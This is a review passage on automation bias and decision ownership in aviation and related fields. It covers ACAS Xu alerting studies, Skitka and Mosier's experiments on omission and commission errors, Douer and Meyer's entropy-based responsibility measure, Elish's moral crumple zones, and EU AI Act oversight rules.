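An alert can change form as an emergency develops. In *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, Smith, Rorie and colleagues had 16 active-duty pilots fly simulated aircraft with an early version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. While there was time, the display showed yellow bands, and the pilot chose a manoeuvre and agreed it with a controller. When a collision became imminent, the system gave a single instruction, such as a heading to turn to, and loaded it into the controls. The pilot then had five seconds to click "Send".

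This last stage is close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts once the human approves. Most of the pilots accepted it, but most opposed letting the aircraft carry out the instruction automatically. Their average rating of that idea was 2.5 out of 5. They wanted the final say so they could stop the aircraft from doing something undesirable. Some would allow automatic manoeuvres if the pilot in command had approved the function.

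A pilot can press a button within five seconds but has little time to check whether the heading is right. New headings could also arrive every five seconds, and some pilots ignored them because the aircraft was already turning. Pilots have the authority to refuse instead of clicking "Send", but their judgement may contribute more earlier, when the bands are on the screen. Smith and colleagues cover only the ratings and interviews from this simulation, and a separate report gives the pilots' performance. The ratings alone cannot show whether the change in guidance helped pilots avoid other aircraft.

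### When the advice is wrong

The pilots in these traffic studies generally had guidance they could follow. A single instruction is riskier when it may be wrong, because the pilot has nothing to compare it with.

Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tail, and the two can require opposite control movements. Nine pilots had a status display, which described the icing. Nine had a command display, which gave instructions for responding, and nine had neither. The researchers varied whether the information was accurate, when the icing began, and how familiar it was.

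Both the status display and the command display helped pilots handle icing when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no display at all. The harm was greatest with the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless the system is perfectly reliable.

A plausible explanation is that a pilot with a status display still has to work out what to do, and may then notice that the description does not fit how the aircraft is behaving. This protection is only partial, because pilots still performed worse with a wrong description than with no display. Each group had nine pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

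In the 1990s, Layton, Smith and McCoy found a similar problem in en-route planning, where pilots choose a new route to avoid bad weather. Some pilots sketched routes themselves and received feedback from the computer, while others also received a proposed route. When the proposed route was poor, pilots who had seen it were more likely to choose it than pilots who had not. They could still sketch their own routes, but they had less reason to do so once the computer had proposed one.

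### Missing events and obeying wrong instructions

Automation bias can cause omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong automated instruction despite contrary evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, includes measurements of both.

In one experiment, 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had ten seconds to respond when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

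| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall performance by about five events in 100. But on the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.4, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

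Students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it was right about 82 percent of the time, when its true rate was 94 percent for each kind of error. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, so distrust may have helped a little.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested ways to reduce these errors. Half the crews had two people, but the second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no significant difference either, and telling students during training that they must verify instructions did not significantly help. Designers should therefore be cautious about relying on a co-pilot or a written reminder to catch wrong advice. Students who learned about automation bias and how to prevent it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong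 instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but learning this had no effect on omission errors.

Results from students doing a simplified task are weak evidence of how often professional pilots would make these errors. Skitka adds that a separate simulator study with pilots at NASA also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no one-person crews for comparison.

### Explaining the recommendation

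Perhaps operators would catch more errors if they could see the reasons for a recommendation. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, tested a NASA tool that recommends diversion airports. Twelve airline pilots each acted as a ground operator, finding somewhere to land for six aircraft per scenario under time pressure. All but one had more than 10,000 hours of flight experience.

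The tool always recommended an airport and runway. In some scenarios, it also gave the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 55 percent. In others, it added the reasons for that probability, such as the weather on the approach. The pilots could look up the underlying data in every scenario.

Trust rose as the tool explained more. Meanwhile, the pilots checked less. They looked at the weather data or approach charts for 62 to 65 percent of recommendations when they had no explanation, but for only 28 to 44 percent when they had a probability or a probability with reasons (p = 0.015). Whether they looked at other airports depended on what the probability was:

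| Best landing available | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The pilots appear to have used the probability to decide where to spend their time. They searched less when the tool reported a safe option and kept searching when it reported a dangerous one. This is sensible if the probabilities are right. The written reasons changed very little, and one pilot proposed a decision method that was effectively the same as the one the tool already used.

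According to the abstract, pilots agreed with the tool more often when it explained more, but the results section shows no significant effect of explanation on agreement. Agreement was high throughout, at 73 to 95 percent. The tool always recommended the best option by its own calculations, so the study cannot show whether pilots who checked less would have missed a bad recommendation.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the recommendation from the information behind it, which such studies usually combine. For each of 120 missions, 142 students had up to a minute to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The system recommended a vehicle for half the missions and was right 82.5 percent of the time. Some students also saw graphs of the system's scores,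 and some saw how it had calculated them. The graphs contained errors on some missions.

Recommendations raised the students' accuracy from 85 to 89 percent, above the system's own accuracy, and cut the time for a correct decision from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds. This is a better result than the icing study would suggest, and it shows that people can improve on imperfect advice when they have time and evidence to check it. Recommendations made the students slightly worse at spotting errors in the graphs (93 percent correct, compared with 94 percent without them).

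The researchers expected the extra information to help most without a recommendation, because students would then study it more carefully. In separate comparisons, the information improved accuracy only when students also received a recommendation. But the benefit did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.28), so the study does not establish that the information helps more with a recommendation, or that it helps equally in both cases.

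The information also took time to read. Students took 14.2 seconds to make correct decisions without it, 19.9 seconds with the scores, and 15.7 seconds with the scores and the calculation. The fuller display was faster, probably because its simple symbols made the scores easier to check, but both displays would be too slow for a pilot with a 15-second warning.

### How reliable an instruction has to be

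An instruction can save enough time to be worth some errors. How many errors depends on three probabilities:

- *B* is the chance that the pilot avoids the danger using bands.
- *R* is the chance of avoiding it with a right instruction.
- *W* is the chance of avoiding it with a wrong one, for example because the pilot notices the mistake.

If the instruction is right a fraction *p* of the time, the pilot succeeds with probability *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*. This exceeds *B* when

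*p* > (*B* − *W*) ÷ (*R* − *W*)

In an example with illustrative numbers, pilots have 25 seconds to avoid a danger. With bands, they succeed 85 percent of the time because some take too long to choose. With an instruction, they succeed 98 percent of the time if it is right, because it is quick to follow, but only 20 percent if it is wrong, because they have little time left to recover. Instructions therefore outperform bands only if they are right in more than (85 − 20) ÷ (98 − 20) = 83 percent of emergencies. If they are right in 90 of 100 emergencies, pilots avoid about 90 dangers, five more than with bands. If they are right in only 80, pilots avoid about 82, three fewer.

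The answer changes with the deadline, as these further invented figures show:

| Time available | Success with bands (*B*) | Success with a right instruction (*R*) | Success with a wrong instruction (*W*) | Instruction must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 95% | 99% | 35% | 94% of the time |
| 25 seconds | 85% | 98% | 20% | 83% of the time |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% of the time |

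When pilots have a minute to respond, bands work nearly as well as a correct instruction, so an instruction adds little and could do much harm if it is wrong. When they have ten seconds, many pilots using bands would run out of time, and even a fairly unreliable instruction would help. This supports showing bands early and giving an instruction late, as ACAS Xu does.

The calculation treats all failures as equally bad. But a pilot who obeys a wrong instruction may turn straight into another aircraft, which is worse than the uncomfortably close pass that may result from choosing too slowly. If a failure after a wrong instruction is five times as bad as any other, the instruction in the 25-second case must be right about 97 percent of the time.

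It also assumes that the bands are never wrong. If the same faulty sensor corrupts both displays, the bands lose some of their advantage and the required reliability falls. The icing study found that wrong descriptions also do harm.

Skitka's averages allow a rough version of the same calculation with real data. Compared with having no aid, students gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event when the aid was right and about 0.52 fewer when it was wrong. The gains and losses would balance if the aid were right about 0.52 ÷ (0.52 + 0.13) = 80 percent of the time. This assumes that students would rely on a worse aid just as heavily, which they might not.

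An average can also hide the cases that matter most. An instruction that is right 99 percent of the time may be wrong mainly in rare conditions, such as unfamiliar icing, when pilots are least able to notice the mistake. A designer would need to do the calculation separately for those conditions.

### What the studies did not measure

The researchers in these studies measured speed, errors, workload, preference, trust and whether operators followed advice, but not decision ownership. Stroeve and colleagues suggest that a single advised route may leave pilots with less agency than bands do, and Gegoff and colleagues make a similar argument about recommendations, but neither group asked participants how far the decisions felt like their own.

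Pilots' preferences are a poor measure of whether they feel a decision is their own. Pilots liked testing their own manoeuvres in one NASA study and disliked it in the next, although they chose the manoeuvre in both. The main difference between the studies was the effort involved. Pilots could also prefer an advised route because it gets them past the other aircraft, while feeling that the system made the decision.

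Pilots can trust a recommendation for reasons that have opposite implications for their ownership of the decision. One pilot might trust it after checking the weather and runway, while another might trust it enough to skip the check. Both might rate their trust six out of seven, but the first has contributed much more to the decision. In Sadler and colleagues' study, trust rose as checking fell, so a designer who relied on the trust ratings could mistake a smaller contribution for a stronger sense of ownership.

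Whether an operator follows the advice is even weaker evidence of ownership. The log entry is the same whether a pilot had already decided on Denver or accepted the suggestion without thinking. Rejecting advice is not a reliable sign of ownership either, since a pilot may do so after misreading the display.

In Skitka's first experiment, students rated how far they agreed that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the map. These two ratings were the closest any of the studies came to measuring ownership of decisions. Students who agreed more made more errors of both kinds. Handing over responsibility may have made them less careful, but they gave the ratings after the task, so those who knew they had relied on the aid may have been describing what they did. The statements also concern responsibility for watching the instruments, and a student could leave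 that job to the aid and still feel responsible for pressing the wrong button.

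## Felt responsibility, actual contribution and formal accountability

Operators can feel responsible for a decision they didn't influence, or influence one without feeling responsible. To tell which has happened, researchers need a measure of the operator's contribution that doesn't depend on the operator's own account. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) test a measure they had developed for people who work with automated advice.

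### The operator's share of a decision

The measure depends on how well an observer could predict the operator's action from the system's output. If the output always gives the action away, the operator has added nothing of their own. If it gives no clue, the choice was entirely the operator's. As a formula:

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

Here *X* is the action the operator selects and *Y* is the system's output, such as a red or green light. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, meaning the observer's uncertainty about the action before seeing the output. It is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over all the actions, where *p* is the probability of each, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the output. It equals *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*), where *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the uncertainty about the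 action and output together. (The paper prints *H*(*X*) instead of *H*(*Y*) in this subtraction, evidently by mistake.)

Suppose a drone overseer can make eight manoeuvres and uses each equally often over many emergencies, so that *H*(*X*) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In each emergency, the system greys out some of the eight, and the overseer is equally likely to pick any of those that remain.

| Manoeuvres left | Uncertainty once the observer knows which are left | Overseer's share |
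|---|---|---|
| One | 0 bits | 0 ÷ 3 = 0% |
| Two | 1 bit | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
| Four | 2 bits | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| All eight | 3 bits | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% |

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to two actions and two outputs, but entropy works in the same way for eight.

The share depends on whether the remaining manoeuvres vary between emergencies, as well as on how many remain. If the system left the same two every time, the overseer would only ever use those two. *H*(*X*) would then also be 1 bit, and the share would be 1 ÷ 1 = 100 percent. The system's output would never change, so it could not help an observer predict the choice. The measure therefore detects dependence on a system's changing advice but does not detect a permanent restriction. If the system left the same single manoeuvre every time, the share would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

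The measure also does not reflect the quality of the choice. An overseer who picks at random scores as high as one who picks for good reasons, and a pseudo-choice can score as high as a real one. The measure can also understate what a skilled operator does. If a pilot and a computer each identify every threat correctly without the other's help, the computer's output predicts the pilot's action perfectly, so the pilot's share is zero. Douer and Meyer accurately call the result the person's "unique" contribution, but a pilot with no unique contribution may still have worked out the whole answer.

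### Whether people judge their share correctly

Douer and Meyer tested the measure with 60 students, who inspected items from an imaginary factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle for 30 seconds. Defective ones tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so students could not always tell which items were defective. A red or green light showed the system's classification, and the student accepted or rejected the item.

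Every student used two systems, one that classified 69 percent of items correctly and one that classified 87 percent correctly. For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that, working alone, they could at best do about as well as the weaker system. The other half had an easier task and could potentially match the stronger system.

The researchers calculated the share that a perfectly rational person would have, then the share that students actually had in their last 50 decisions with each system. Students also rated their contribution from 1 to 7.

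| Student's ability | System's accuracy | Theoretical share | Measured share | Student's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Lower | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Higher | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Higher | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The ratings followed the measured shares closely, but the second row shows that a larger contribution can make performance worse. These students should have followed the better system almost every time. They overruled it often enough that they distinguished good items from bad less well than the system did alone. A designer who tried to maximise the operator's share could therefore increase mistakes.

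In a second experiment, all 30 students had the harder task, and both systems were good at distinguishing defective items from intact ones. One system showed a red light for 80 percent of items, but only about half of those were defective. The students' measured share was 85 percent with this system, compared with 43 percent with the one that gave fewer false alarms. Their own ratings were also higher, at 4.2 compared with 2.3. Frequent false alarms leave the operator with more to decide.

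Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the correlation between average measured shares and average ratings was 0.94. This is encouraging, but a correlation across six averages is weak evidence that any one student judged correctly. In both experiments, the ratings were more strongly associated with how good the system seemed than with the student's measured share. An operator might therefore misjudge their own contribution because an interface makes the system look better than it is.

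The ratings came from three questions about how much students had used the system and whether they could have done as well without it, not about blame. Students were asked separately whether a person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Lower-ability students with the better system gave this an average of 4.3, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The questions differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people may hold someone responsible for a decision even when that person contributed little to it.

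### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame as the nearest human, even if that person had only limited control. This would protect the reputation of the technology and of the people who built it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

Her aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Brazil to France in 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled back on his control stick, probably in panic, and the aircraft stalled. The other pilot sometimes pushed forward, but neither could feel the other's movements through his own stick. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, the aircraft hit the Atlantic,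 killing all 228 people on board.

The stall warning made matters worse. When the nose was extremely high, the computer classed its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the "Stall" warning resumed.

The French investigators listed the pilots' responses, the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish also points to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot that disconnects and gives the pilot the specified time to take over is considered to have worked correctly, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

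Elish's argument is about public blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. The pilots also made real mistakes, and by her own account they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. But a pilot can make a serious mistake and still get more of the blame than their control over the situation justifies.

She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered when one had, so the technicians could not have known. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped most of the blame. An operator therefore seems more likely to become a moral crumple zone when they appear to have been able to do something.

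### When a menu becomes a record of choice

A menu of options shows alternatives that the operator could apparently have chosen. Suppose a log shows that three manoeuvres appeared on a pilot's screen at 14:03:10 and that the pilot selected the second at 14:03:16. If a collision follows, an investigator can ask why the pilot did not choose the first or third. The log may not show whether the system left out a better manoeuvre, or whether six seconds was long enough to compare three. A pilot who obeyed a single call of "Climb" could answer the investigator by saying that the system offered no other option.

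*The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, recommends keeping records of this kind, logging who approved an AI system's recommendation and when. It also argues that showing the system's confidence changes who is accountable, because someone who approves a low-confidence recommendation knows it might be wrong. This is one engineer's opinion, but an employer could easily use the same reasoning against an operator who had seconds to choose among three options, all marked uncertain.

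A record can also protect the operator, for example by showing that all three options were bad or that the system ranked the fatal one first. Investigators could reconstruct what the operator saw, as the pilots' associations want, only if the log included the options the system rejected and how long the screen was visible, as well as the button the operator pressed.

Investigators' inferences from the log also matter. According to Devitt (2022), a person is morally to blame for harm only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to decide. Writing about military targeting, she fears that AI systems will put good people in positions where they can't meet these conditions, and that society will punish them anyway. The time available affects whether an operator meets each condition, and the presence of three buttons on a screen doesn't establish that any of them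 were met.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose a similar test for negligence. An operator who follows bad advice without checking may be negligent if contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the right expertise could have recognised the conflict with reasonable effort. Evidence somewhere in the system doesn't count if the workload or the design made it impractical to find. By this test, a pilot who had six seconds to compare the options but needed twelve was not negligent.

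The idea that a longer menu leads to more blame is still a guess. Researchers could test it by giving mock investigators accident reports that differ only in how many options the operator had.

### What the rules require

American aviation law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Elish notes that this wording has not changed for decades and that courts have consistently upheld it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary, but must explain the deviation in writing if the regulator asks.

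Formal responsibility does not shrink as automation takes over more of the decision. A pilot who follows every TCAS II advisory has a contribution of zero on Douer and Meyer's measure, because the advisory completely predicts the pilot's response, yet that pilot remains responsible for the flight. This rule is practical because passengers and controllers need to know who is in charge, but it is unfair for investigators to treat the pilot's formal responsibility as evidence of what the pilot contributed.

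EASA's main guidance on AI that assists crews is a non-binding 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It distinguishes systems that inform the crew or support their decisions from systems that also act under the crew's direction or supervision. The crew keeps full authority over a system that only supports decisions. EASA also asks developers to consider how urgent a situation is when deciding when to show an explanation. The formal EASA rules mentioned earlier were still only a proposal in September 2026.

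Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers.

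Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the EU must take the act's standards for high-risk systems into account when writing aviation rules about AI. The act does not cover military systems, so it does not help the operator of an air-defence battery.

None of these rules sets a minimum or maximum number of options. Article 14 comes closest because it requires that operators be able to override the system, which they cannot do if they can only accept its choice. A single recommendation would pass if the operator could reject it, but even a menu of six options might not if the operator could not refuse them all. With some exceptions, the article also requires at least two people to separately verify a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

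A rule that only requires human involvement can be easy to satisfy. Douer and Meyer cite the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to certain important decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation can respond by adding an employee who relies almost entirely on the system's output. That employee could contribute close to nothing to the decisions, but people with complaints would be able to blame them.

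### Having to justify a decision

Accountability can also change how people decide. Operators who know they will have to explain a choice may check the evidence more carefully before making it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this idea in 2000 with a simulated flight task and an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the researchers also found that belief in the computer's superior judgement was only weakly related to commission errors, and attributed automation bias mainly to people saving mental effort. That would explain why accountability helped, since it gives people a reason to make the effort.

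The result only partly held for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in 1998. Imposing accountability on some of the pilots made no significant difference to their performance, but those who said they felt accountable behaved differently from the others. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 abstract on parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, describes the same pattern. In both groups, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

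The researchers could not randomly assign pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without one causing the other. Pilots also already know that they answer for their flights, so an experimenter's reminder may add little. The reminder could have more effect on students in a laboratory, who normally answer to nobody.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. They were the student experiment from 2000 and a study by Shah and Bliss (2017), which is the closest thing to a replication because it also found that accountability significantly changed performance.

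Wilkins then ran an experiment in which 40 people shared resources with an automated partner in a computer game. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed nobody was collecting data. Expecting an interview significantly affected how many resources people shared and both partners' scores, but not how ready people felt to justify their decisions or how heavy they found the workload. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) appears to report on the same 40 people, so the two reports count as one experiment. The experiment did not measure whether anyone followed wrong advice.

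Even without automation, accountability doesn't always improve judgement. In two experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), people had to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. They became less confident on those trials but no more accurate.

Fear of blame could even increase reliance on advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour. They preferred to use the tools anyway because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A pilot who expects an inquiry might likewise follow a doubtful recommendation because it is easier to defend than their own choice. An employer who wants careful checking would have to ask how the pilot reached the decision, and accept a well-reasoned refusal to follow the advice even if it turned out badly.

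### Deliberate friction and its cost

Having to explain a decision afterwards takes no time during the emergency, but another proposal is to slow the operator down before the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues call this "epistemic friction" and discuss two tools for it. A reflection machine prompts people to examine their reasons, for example with questions about the arguments against a choice. A defeater is information that undermines a reason to trust the advice, such as a note that the system has no data on traffic.

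One argument for friction is that effortless advice can weaken checking. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist, which presumably left more of the checking to them. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, published in Tech Policy Press, reports that people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation, and later became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

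But the form of the friction matters. A fixed message, such as the word "Verify," which did not help Skitka's students, is easy to ignore, and clicking through it takes time without requiring any thought. A note that names a specific gap in the data gives the operator something to check.

Friction can also prevent good decisions. In a pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They adopted advice that contradicted their own estimate in 67 of 560 cases, which made 38 estimates worse and 29 better. If a prompt had persuaded them to keep their own estimate in half of the cases of each kind, it would have prevented 19 harmful changes and 14 or 15 helpful ones.

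The delay can also cause failures. Suppose an alert gives wrong advice in 10 of 100 emergencies, and operators would follow it in eight of those. Suppose also that asking them a question helps them catch two of these eight errors. The question is worth asking only if the extra seconds and any correct advice it leads operators to reject together cause fewer than two failures across all 100 emergencies.

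A collision alert leaves almost no time for such a question. In the two TCAS II examples worked out earlier, a pilot who reacted within five seconds had about 110 feet more separation than the target. At a climb rate of 25 feet per second, a delay of 110 ÷ 25 = 4.4 seconds would use up that margin. Reading a question and thinking seriously about the answer could easily take longer. The question would also delay the pilot's response to every correct advisory.

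Friction suits diversions better, at least when the aircraft has enough fuel. When Hamburg closed in the simulator study, pilots had about an hour before landing, and many overlooked the traffic heading for Hanover. A question about what might make Hanover unavailable would have taken only ten seconds of that hour. Designers could also schedule such questions during cruise or in the briefing before take-off, when operators can commit to a plan in advance.

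The "Send" button in the early version of ACAS Xu added a little friction, but clicking it would leave a record that the pilot had approved the heading. Logging what was on the screen and for how long would at least let an investigator see how little time the pilot had to check.
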